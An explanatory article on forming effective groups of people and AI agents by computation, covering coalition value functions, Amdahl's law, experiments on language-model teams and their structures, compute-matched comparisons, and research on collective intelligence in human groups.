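# Forming effective groups of people and AI agents by computation

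## What it means to form a group by computation

Forming a group by computation means using a program to decide who should work together. For example, a program might choose which students share a project or which AI models work on a question. Teachers and managers have long made such choices by hand. Computer scientists began to automate them in the 1990s, first for software agents, later for people, and most recently for teams of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

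Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a working example. Fugu looks like a single language model to its user, but it is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to a pool of models from several companies, and combines the results. The basic version only reads the user's request and picks one model from the pool to handle it. To train it, the company ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers, averaged each model's score on each question, and taught the orchestrator to favour the models that had scored higher. A slower version, Fugu-Ultra, picks several models and devises a workflow for them. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) gives an example of such a workflow, in which each step specifies a model, a subtask in plain language, and the earlier steps whose results the model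 may read.

*Coalition Structure Generation*, a 2015 survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, splits the process into three activities: deciding who goes with whom, working out how each group's members should coordinate, and dividing the reward. Fugu does the first when it picks the models and the second when it writes their workflow. It can skip the third because language models receive no share of the fee. A manager who has chosen four engineers for a project still has to plan how they will work together and divide what the group gains. Engineers expect pay and credit, and may leave if another team offers more.

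### Agents, teams and the value of a group

An agent is anything that perceives, decides and acts, so a person, a robot and a program can all be agents. An LLM agent is controlled by a large language model and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A group is any set of agents, and a team is a group working towards a shared goal. In game theory, a coalition is a set of agents that could act together, whether or not they do.

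Group composition means deciding which agents belong to a group, as distinct from organising their work. Computer scientists mostly call this step "team formation". *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016) points out that organisational psychologists use the same phrase for a later stage, when the members learn to work together and settle their roles.

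To compare possible groups, a program needs a number for each. The value function v gives this number, where v(C) is the result that coalition C would achieve. For three engineers, v is a list of seven numbers, one for each engineer, each pair and the trio. For n agents, the list has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, which is more than four billion for 32 agents. Nobody measures them all, so most practical methods estimate v from something easier to measure.

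Two assumptions are also implicit in the notation. The first is that a group's result depends only on its own members, not on how everyone else is grouped. This fails where groups compete or get in each other's way, and Rahwan and colleagues treat those cases separately. The second is that somebody has already decided how the members will work.

*You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the second assumption explicit by writing a team's result as score(T, c, d), where T is the team, c the method of collaboration and d the task. In one experiment, the researchers chose teams of four from ten models built on the same base model but trained on different data. The four best solo performers on a set of school mathematics problems scored 73.9% when a program ranked their answers in pairs and fused the best ones. The same four scored 60.2% when they took turns criticising and revising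 a shared draft, and 31.4% when the researchers merged their parameters into a single model. The best model working alone scored 65.6%.

So these four models made a good team or a terrible one depending on how their work was organised. Choosing members and organising their work are separate tasks, but a program can't score a choice of members until someone has specified how they will work.

### Three meanings of "more than the sum of its parts"

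People who write about teams often promise a group that is more than the sum of its parts. This can mean that the group does better than its average member, its best member, or all its members working separately. If Ana fixes 10 software bugs a week working alone and Ben fixes 6, together they would have to fix more than 8, 10 or 16 bugs a week, respectively.

| Bugs fixed by the pair in a week | More than the average member (8) | At least the best member (10) | At least the sum (16) |
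|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | no | no |
| 12 | yes | yes | no |
| 17 | yes | yes | yes |

A pair that fixes 9 bugs shows weak synergy because it beats the average of its members, while a pair that fixes 12 shows strong synergy because it matches or beats its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, take this distinction from organisational psychology and measure how far a team falls short of strong synergy. They subtract the team's result from the best member's result, then divide the difference by the best member's result. For the pair that fixes 9 bugs, the shortfall is (10 − 9)/10, or 10%.

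Only at 16 or above does the group reach an actual sum. Game theorists call a value function superadditive if v(A∪B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for every two coalitions A and B that have no member in common. This is a demand on the whole list of values, so one productive pair doesn't establish it. (The "≥" also means that merely equalling the sum is enough.)

The right standard depends on what the members would otherwise be doing. If the manager needs one person for the job and cannot tell who is better, the alternative is to pick at random, which yields the members' average in the long run. If the manager knows that Ana is better, the group should be compared with Ana. If Ana and Ben would both be fixing bugs anyway, the group should be compared with their combined output. A pair that fixes 12 bugs a week then falls four short, even though it fixes more than either would alone.

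Superadditivity suits results that can be added together, such as sales or deliveries. It doesn't work for percentages, because if Ana can answer 70% of the questions on a test and Ben 60%, their team can't score 130%. Tests of language models usually report the share of correct answers, so it is more useful to compare a group's score with those of its average member and its best member.

If the value function is superadditive, merging two groups never lowers the total value. Merging can continue until all the agents are in a single group, so that group is at least as good as any other arrangement, as *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) sets out. If the inequality runs the other way, making the function subadditive, all the agents should work alone. The best arrangement is known in advance in both cases, which is why *GRASP for the Coalition Structure Formation Problem* (2010)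 deals only with value functions that are neither superadditive nor subadditive.

Superadditivity can fail when being in one group makes its members less productive, for example because they have to attend meetings or share a tool that only one of them can use at a time. Otherwise, Ana and Ben could sit in the same office, ignore each other and still fix 16 bugs. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* formalizes this: the value function is superadditive when a coalition may use all of its members' combined capacity, but several smaller groups can do better than one big one when some limit prevents that.

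### Saxena's proposal

Nripsuta Saxena's *Computational Group Selection* (2021) is a short research proposal for a model that would select people with the right skills to form a group greater than the sum of its parts, though Saxena does not specify in which of the three senses. The model could choose a whole group at once, as a university does with its incoming class, or add a few people to an existing team. Saxena also wanted to save labour. Harvard received more than 57,000 applications in 2021, and committees go through several rounds of review before they decide.

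Saxena noticed that a firm wants a group that will make a product, whereas a university wants students who will learn from one another's experience. The computational work she knew of had covered only the workplace. Because the goals and constraints both differ, a value function for one setting would be of little use in the other. For example, a product team may need at least two developers and a product manager, while a class may need athletes to replace those about to graduate.

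Saxena found that much of the research on why some groups achieve more than the sum of their members concerned pairs, and proposed starting with people who choose groups for a living. Researchers would interview admissions officers and hiring managers and watch them work to learn which traits they look for. They would use those traits to decide what data to collect, and only then build a system.

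Saxena herself saw the problem with this plan. Committees can check how the applicants they admitted did, but they never find out how those they rejected would have done, because no university can run the same year again with a different class. A program trained on their decisions would learn what committees like, and research on hiring suggests that this includes people who resemble the committee. The problem is much smaller for AI models. Sakana AI could run every model in its pool on every training question, including the models it would never pick for that question, and Cao and colleagues could assemble any four models and test them.

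Saxena still wanted human judgement in the process. Managers might interview the model's top-ranked candidates. This would keep some of the managers' intuition but could also let their biases back in. She called equity perhaps the most important question. Designers can correct only the biases they know about, so she recommended involving many kinds of stakeholders in development and testing, and putting strict overseers in charge of the process.

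The proposal is less detailed about testing. Saxena suggested judging a work team by targets taken from the job, such as sales or a product launch. She suggested judging a class by graduation rates and the number of students who leave with a job or a place in graduate school, which would take about four years to measure. But most students in a strong class will graduate whether or not they help one another. To show that the group itself achieved something, a test also needs an estimate of how the same people would have done apart or in other groups, and none of these measures includes one.

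Saxena's last question is about later applicants. A selection system affects people and society, and those effects shape the pool of people who apply in later years. Most fairness research at the time treated selection as a single decision with no later effects. Saxena expected little progress, and little adoption, until researchers learned to handle this feedback.

### The work that came before

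Saxena knew of only two earlier computational works. One was Goran Kuljanin's 2011 study of how patterns of collaboration affect teams of five. The other was a 2017 paper by Christopher McComb, Jonathan Cagan and Kenneth Kotovsky on the best size and interaction frequency for design teams. There was a good deal more, but much of it went under the names "coalition formation" and "multi-agent systems", which may be part of why she missed it.

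Until the 1990s, research on coalitions was mainly theoretical. Game theorists analysed which outcomes are fair or stable, and paid less attention to how a computer might find good coalitions. Rahwan and colleagues credit the first algorithmic attempts to Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus, to Steven Ketchpel, and to Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein. At the end of the decade, Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues introduced a method for dividing agents into groups that guarantees a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. These algorithms typically take the value function as given. That can be reasonable for software agents in a well-defined setting, but for people, working out the value function is the hardest part of Saxena's problem.

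In 2009 Theodoros Lappas, Kun Liu and Evimaria Terzi applied the problem to people in a social network, looking for a set of experts who cover the required skills and can communicate easily. *Optimizing Team Staffing*, a 2022 review by Boyce-Jacino and Harrington for the US Army Research Institute, traces a long line of later work back to that paper. Team-Maker, a tool from 2010, lets instructors choose criteria for student groups, such as whether members should have similar or dissimilar grades. It assigns students at random, then repeatedly swaps two at a time to better meet those criteria.

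Some of this early work came close to Saxena's central question. In 2012, nine years before the proposal, Somchaya Liemhetcharat and Manuela Veloso tried to learn the value function from evidence. They watched pairs and triples of agents at work and built a graph from the results, in which the distance between two agents indicates how well they work together. Their program then used the graph to choose larger teams.

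Andrejczuk and colleagues brought the computing research together with what psychologists knew about human teams. They examined both fields using six questions: who the members are, what the task is, why the team exists (its objective), how it organises itself, when tasks arrive, and where the team works (its surroundings).

Computer science and psychology had complementary gaps. In many of their models, computer scientists treated a skill as something an agent either had or lacked, and assumed that the skill never changed and that the agent always used it. Psychologists studied people who learn, forget and lose interest, inside organisations that help or hinder them, and counted members' satisfaction and stress as part of a team's performance. But they had no algorithm for using these findings to choose members. Both fields also had few models of the team as a whole. They mostly added up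 the members' abilities or recorded whether the team could do the task at all.

Andrejczuk and colleagues also report, as a crucial finding of both fields, that members must differ for a team to perform at its best, but the evidence they cite supports a narrower claim. A 2007 meta-analysis by Sujin and Irwin Horwitz linked differences in education and expertise to better performance, but found no clear link for traits such as age, gender or ethnicity. In computing, Leandro Marcolino and colleagues proved in 2013 that a varied team of voting agents can beat a team of copies of the strongest agent. This requires at least one member to be more likely than the strongest agent to choose the best action in at least one situation.

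Six years after the survey, Boyce-Jacino and Harrington still found the two literatures largely distinct. Most of the 35 papers they selected came from engineering and computing, and only eight came from psychology or management. They describe the computational problem as having a pool of candidates, constraints such as team size, and an objective to maximise, and nearly all of this work fits that description. They left out papers on teams of only AI agents because they were interested in human factors, but Cao and colleagues' problem has exactly the same form, with language models as the candidates.

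## Deciding whether a task needs a group, and of what size and structure

The methods described so far start with a pool of candidates and the assumption that a team is needed. Often one agent would be the better choice, because a team usually costs more to run and on some tasks does worse than a single member would alone.

Some tasks need a group because no single agent has all the required skills, tools or permissions. A surgical operation, for example, needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist. The decision is harder when one agent could finish the task alone. A group is then worth forming only if it would finish sooner or do better work.

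### How much of the task can run in parallel

A rough estimate of the time a group could save takes four steps:

1. List the subtasks and estimate how long each would take one agent.
2. Mark which subtasks depend on the results of others.
3. Add up the time for the subtasks that several agents could do at once, and divide it by the total. This is the parallel share, p.
4. Work out the speedup that p allows, and compare it with the cost of coordination.

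Suppose one agent needs ten hours to write a handbook: one for the outline, eight for the eight chapters and one for the final edit. Several agents can write chapters at the same time, but the outline must come first and the edit last, so p, the fraction of the work that agents can do in parallel, is 0.8.

Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers with several processors, gives the speedup from s agents as S = 1/((1−p) + p/s). The serial part, 1−p, takes just as long however many agents there are, while the parallel part, p, is shared equally among them. Five agents would write the handbook 2.8 times as fast, in 3.6 hours.

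| Parallel share | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

If only a fifth of the work is parallel, even an unlimited supply of agents saves just 20% of the time.

The formula can underestimate the time needed, because work comes in whole pieces. Eight chapters don't divide evenly among five agents, so three of them must write two chapters each, and the handbook takes four hours. Four agents would finish in the same time.

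Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part. Suppose a job has twenty equal subtasks, ten that form a chain and ten that are independent. One agent can work down the chain while another does the rest, so two agents finish in half the time, but Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.33. For jobs like this, a better upper limit on the speedup is the smaller of the number of agents and the ratio of the time one agent would need for the whole job to the time needed for the longest chain.

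Coordination also takes time. If each of the five handbook writers also spends half an hour reading the others' chapters, the job takes 4.5 hours and uses 12.5 hours of work instead of ten. Using five writers is worth the extra work only if the deadline is close, such as tomorrow.

### A test with twenty coding subtasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of language models obey Amdahl's law. Each job consisted of twenty short Python functions for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a drawing program. The researchers varied how many functions depended on one another, which sets p, the parallel fraction in Amdahl's law. Eighteen functions were independent in the highly parallel version (p = 0.9), ten formed a chain in the mixed version (p = 0.5), and sixteen formed a chain in the highly serial version (p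 = 0.2). Each team had one to five copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and the researchers ran every condition five times.

In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before work began, giving each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the predicted order, with teams gaining most on the highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. But the typical speedup on the highly parallel jobs was only 2.19, significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall. Claude's speedup, analyzed separately, was not significantly below the limit.

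Mieczkowski and colleagues treat Amdahl's figure as an upper bound, but agents working on independent functions didn't have to wait for the chain of dependent ones to finish. If all the functions took equally long, five agents could have finished the highly parallel job 5 times faster, rather than 3.57 times. So the teams lost more time than the comparison with Amdahl's figure suggests.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent one another messages about who would do what.

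| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work and started functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. The agents also talked a lot, and in one Gemini run 45% of the replies contributed nothing. Several of those replies congratulated a teammate on finishing.

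The one advantage of self-organised teams was that they spent less time waiting, because faster agents could pick up slower agents' unfinished work.

The comparison probably overstates how well the self-organised teams performed. The researchers repeated up to twice any run that hit the time limit, and left out those that still failed. Only self-organised teams needed these repeats, 91 in all.

Working faster also required more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. On highly serial jobs with work assigned in advance, teams were 1.13 times faster than one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

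In these jobs, unusually, the dependencies were known from the start and every function had a precise specification. A manager who has to discover the dependencies along the way will make worse assignments than the program did.

### Four structures for a team

Time is only half of the question, because a team may also get more or fewer answers right. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

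- In an **independent** team, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their outputs at the end.
- In a **decentralised** team, every agent can message every other, and they debate until they agree.
- In a **centralised** team, the agents communicate only with an orchestrator, which also checks their results.
- A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator but also lets the members exchange some messages directly.

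(The teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralised had a fixed assignment made by a program, which is much cheaper than an orchestrator that reads and replies.)

The later version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but one had been withdrawn before they added the last two benchmarks. All the structures used the same tools and instructions, and the researchers tried to equalise computation by giving the single agent more rounds of work.

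The percentages for teams in this table are relative changes, so +80.8% means that the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office workflows | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
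| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office workflows (+5.6%). Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%, so always using a team would have brought no gain on average. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven configurations on ten benchmarks using the older GPT-4.1 and also found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

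The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To analyse a company, one agent can read the regulatory news while a second searches the official filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third did anything useful, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

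The study's most quoted figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of an earlier version, reports both figures. The later version explains that they estimate how much extra work results from failures between agents, based on the tokens in the records of each run. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures also didn't help to predict scores once the researchers had taken other features of coordination into account.

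In the independent teams, the program joined the members' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Voting gives a team some protection against one member's mistake, but this experiment provides no evidence about teams that vote.

### Predicting which structure will work

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The equation explained about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). The earlier version, with four benchmarks, had an R² of 0.513.

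Most of the equation adds very little, since a much shorter one that uses only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360.

Yet the researchers report that their equation picks the best of the five structures in 87% of held-out cases. Both figures can be right, because choosing a structure only requires ranking them correctly. If the equation predicts 60% for a centralised team and 50% for a single agent, and the true scores are 40% and 30%, both predictions are twenty points too high but the choice is still right. The held-out cases also came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the equation had already been fitted to other models' results on those tasks. The researchers compare the 87% with random choice (20%) and with a model based only on ability (54%). A stronger baseline would be to copy whichever structure had worked best for other models on the same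 benchmark.

The equation did not identify the best team structure for newer models. In web research tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best with all three, scoring 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team scored highest each time.

The study's best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since an agent that is usually right leaves less for teammates to correct, while communicating with them takes just as much work. The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The study's equation represents this effect with a term that multiplies the single agent's score by a measure of the number of agents. The term has the expected negative sign, but it is no longer statistically significant when the researchers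 allow for the fact that the 260 configurations were tested on only six benchmarks and so are not independent (its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105).

Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, and cite a different term that does survive the correction. That term shows only that teams score well on the tasks where single agents score well.

The individual results are mixed too. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, though with only twenty tasks in each. On office workflows, however, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. A score above 45% is therefore a reason to test a single agent properly before building a team, but a team may still do better.

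### Whether equal budgets handicap teams

Kim and colleagues report a matched budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, which leaves roughly 670 tokens for each. A hybrid team took about 44 turns, or roughly 110 tokens each. It is hardly surprising that an agent with room for a short paragraph plans badly. (The accounting is also puzzling. The paper reports that hybrid teams had a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, with nearly the same success rate, which can't be true if both used the same total. Some tokens must have fallen outside the matched budget.)

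So perhaps teams lost because the experimenters gave them too few tokens. A test that gives a team and a single agent equal token budgets is called a compute-matched comparison. The argument for it is that tokens cost money, and if a team wins by using ten times as many, the buyer should know what one agent could have done with that many.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. With equal thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams. The experiment covered four models, two benchmarks and five team structures, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The theoretical argument for single agents rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states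 that processing a message can never add information about its source. When one agent summarises its findings for another, the summary can contain no more information than the first agent had. A single agent that keeps everything therefore has at least as much to work with.

Simple voting is another low-compute alternative to a team. In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. *PACE* (2026) compared team strategies with self-consistency at the same measured number of tokens, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One strategy scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency, which is within the margin of error, and another scored 7.2 points lower. A third scored 7.3 points higher, but the self-consistency answers it was compared with had a smaller token budget.

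The theorem assumes, though, that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, the text it has in front of it. Real models get worse as that text grows. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) call this loss an "attention tax" and work out when it matters. A team avoids some of it by giving each agent a fresh context, but incurs a "handoff tax" because each summary passed between agents loses some information.

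Their example is an agent checking a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, and that a single agent's failure rate climbs to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff costs about a 2% chance of failure. From these figures one can calculate how often a single agent would finish without an error, and how often a relay of agents would if each took up to five transactions:

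| Transactions | One agent | Relay of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | close to 0% | 16% |

The numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen measured both taxes for one model on a real ledger task. They predicted that the relay would overtake the single agent at ten transactions. The relay won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested nothing shorter than 20, so they did not check the predicted crossing point.

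This is an unusual reason to form a team, since the work is entirely serial and, by Amdahl's law, adding agents would not speed it up. It may not need a second agent, because a single agent can clear finished work out of its own context, though it would have the same handoff overhead.

A team's design matters as much as its budget. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which self-consistency beat six automated team-building systems in almost every case, often for less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a lot of context, an expert-designed division of work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

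A team can use fewer tokens than a single agent. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team, because every request to it included the instructions for all the roles, while each team member received only its own. The team was slightly less accurate than the single agent with reasoning models and slightly more accurate with other models. A single agent that loaded only the instructions it needed would presumably close most of the gap in token use.

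### What teams add to the models of 2026

Developers' own tests suggest that the ceiling may not be a general law. These tests use strong models and give teams far more tokens than Kim and colleagues did. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a team of ten copies scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. That was 3.1 points above the best single agent. Each member could use up to a million tokens, about 200 times the average budget in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

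So a team still helped a model that was already right about 90% of the time, twice the supposed ceiling. The gain doesn't seem to be shrinking. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a team, a difference of 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have organised their teams differently.

The team of five was also 5.6 times faster than a single agent allowed ten million tokens, and the team of ten was 5.9 times faster. Five agents dividing the same work could be at most five times faster, so the teams must also have done less work in sequence. Cost rose with the number of agents. Ten agents with a million tokens each nominally have the same allowance as the single agent, which makes this comparison closer to fair than most. However, Anthropic, the developer, ran the test itself and has a financial interest in the result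 because it sells tokens.

On ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation, five copies of Opus 5 reached a 60% pass rate on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as one copy. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a twofold speedup for five agents on the same benchmark, counting the time agents spend waiting for one another. Both teams used more tokens than a single agent. Another arrangement, in which a lead agent starts helpers as it needs them, was slower than the five-agent team but ended with the highest score.

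Single agents are starting to do some of the parallel work themselves. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 made an average of 10.4 parallel tool calls per run, while the older Opus 4.8 made none. Fable 5 searches code, reads files and runs tests at the same time. A second agent can't save the time that the first already saves this way, so any estimate of p for a team should account for what one agent already does in parallel.

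### Choosing the size

More members mean more conversation. If every agent talks to every other, five agents form ten pairs and ten agents form 45. With an orchestrator, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of members. Kim and colleagues found that total turns grew roughly as the 1.72nd power of team size, so doubling a team more than triples its turns. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning.

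In their own, less strict test of larger teams, they ran one, three, five, seven and nine agents on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the performance of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off or peaked with fewer. Weaker models seem to benefit more from extra agents. In groups that have to agree on an answer, adding members can also dilute the influence of the most knowledgeable one.

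A centralised team also needs a leader, and it isn't clear whether that should be the strongest member. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that small models led by an orchestrator beat much larger single models on tasks with many tools, and that the orchestrator's ability mattered more than the workers'. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on web research, where a team combining a weak and a strong model from the same company did better when the strong one was the worker. The differences were only two to five points on about a hundred tasks, so this is thin evidence for putting the weaker model in charge.

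The safest way to choose a group's size is to start small and measure the speedup, which Amdahl's law can then convert into an estimate of p, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel. Five copies of Fable 5.1 were twice as fast as one on ProgramBench, which gives an effective p of about 0.63, with coordination overhead already included. If adding five more agents created no further overhead, the ten would be about 2.3 times as fast as one, and would take an eighth less time than the team of five.

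## What predicts how well people work together, and with AI

A manager who wants a team of three can test every candidate alone, but the scores leave out two things. Some people raise or lower the output of any team they join, and some combinations of people work better than others. A simple model adds these effects together:

group result = individual skills + individual team effects + fit between each pair

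Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can fix 10, 6 and 5 software bugs a week alone. Carla answers everyone's questions, which helps any team she joins fix 4 more. Ana and Ben know the same part of the code and get in each other's way, so a team with both of them fixes 2 fewer. The trio fixes 21 + 4 − 2 = 23 bugs a week. With thirty candidates, researchers would have to estimate each person's skill, each person's effect on a team, and how well each of the 435 pairs works together, so they have looked for shortcuts.

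### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which is why a short intelligence test can predict so much. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether the same is true of groups.

Two studies included 699 people. In the first, 40 randomly assembled groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was to design a building.

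The researchers first correlated the groups' scores on each pair of tasks. The average correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.28 in the first study, so groups that did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the rest. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a hidden quantity that could account for these correlations. The strongest factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the next for only 18%. A group's value on the strongest factor is its collective intelligence, or c.

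The 43% adds little to the average correlation of 0.28, which guarantees that the first factor accounts for at least 42% of the variation across five tasks. Even if the tasks had nothing in common, it would account for at least 20%. The better evidence is that c predicted results on a task outside the test. Its correlation with the checkers score was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. In the second study, its correlation with the design task score was 0.28, or about 8% of the variation. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with the final task score in both studies, which was not statistically significant.

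Groups had a higher c if their members scored well on a test of social sensitivity, which involves judging people's emotions from photographs of their eyes. Groups with more women also had a higher c, mostly because the women scored better on this test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower c. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

The data don't show that individual intelligence is almost irrelevant, although the finding attracted a lot of attention partly because it seemed to show this. With 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. Random assignment also produces groups with similar averages, because strong and weak members tend to balance out. A manager who puts the three strongest candidates together creates a bigger difference in average ability than existed between most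 of these groups.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed the evidence from 19 samples. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, but every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Credé and Howardson had reanalysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across tasks. Bates and Gupta had found that the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that c is little more than individual intelligence.

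Rowe and colleagues also combined the studies that had tested whether c predicts performance on an outside task. The average correlation was 0.26, but all except one of these studies came from Woolley's circle. Group members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with group performance, based on five samples. Earlier meta-analyses, covering many more kinds of group research, had found a correlation of 0.28. About 80% of the studies in the review were too small to detect the effects they were looking for.

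Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) answered with a much larger dataset in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, covering 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How the group collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by the members' skill and then the group's composition. Collaboration was about twice as important as skill, according to the university's announcement, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021).

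Woolley and Malone co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 one. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies were the team's own, and that the analysis left out published studies by others, most of which had conflicting results. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't explain why other laboratories got different results. The choice of tasks may be one reason. Rowe and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found a single factor in well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but not in planning, creative work or negotiation.

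Rowe and colleagues also ran their own test, with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors, one for reasoning and one for vocabulary, fitted the scores better than a single factor did, though by the usual standards even that fit was poor. They reported that none of Woolley's three features had a significant correlation with group performance. The estimates themselves are more informative:

| Feature of the group | Correlation in Woolley and colleagues | Correlation in Rowe and colleagues |
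|---|---|---|
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Unequal turn-taking | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Average individual intelligence | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The result for social sensitivity is almost identical, and failed to reach significance only because there were so few groups. The results for turn-taking and the proportion of women have the opposite sign. Social sensitivity is therefore the most likely of the three to be a real predictor, though the eyes test measures it coarsely. As *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes, many people score near the top, which makes them hard to tell apart.

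The original team has since refined its theory. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 1,356 groups and found that a model with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) explained the data better than the alternatives they tried.

Even if c is real, it is of limited use for choosing members, because a group has to exist before anyone can measure it, and thirty candidates can form 4,060 different trios. The quality of collaboration has the same limitation, since researchers can observe it only once the group is at work. Good collaboration may also be partly a result of the group doing well. Both measures are more useful for deciding whether to keep a team than for putting one together.

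### People who make any team better

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, measured the individual team effect directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Test each person alone on the skills that the group tasks will require.
2. Assign people at random to a group, then to another group, and so on.
3. Predict each group's score from its members' individual scores.
4. For each person, average the differences between the actual and predicted scores of all their groups.

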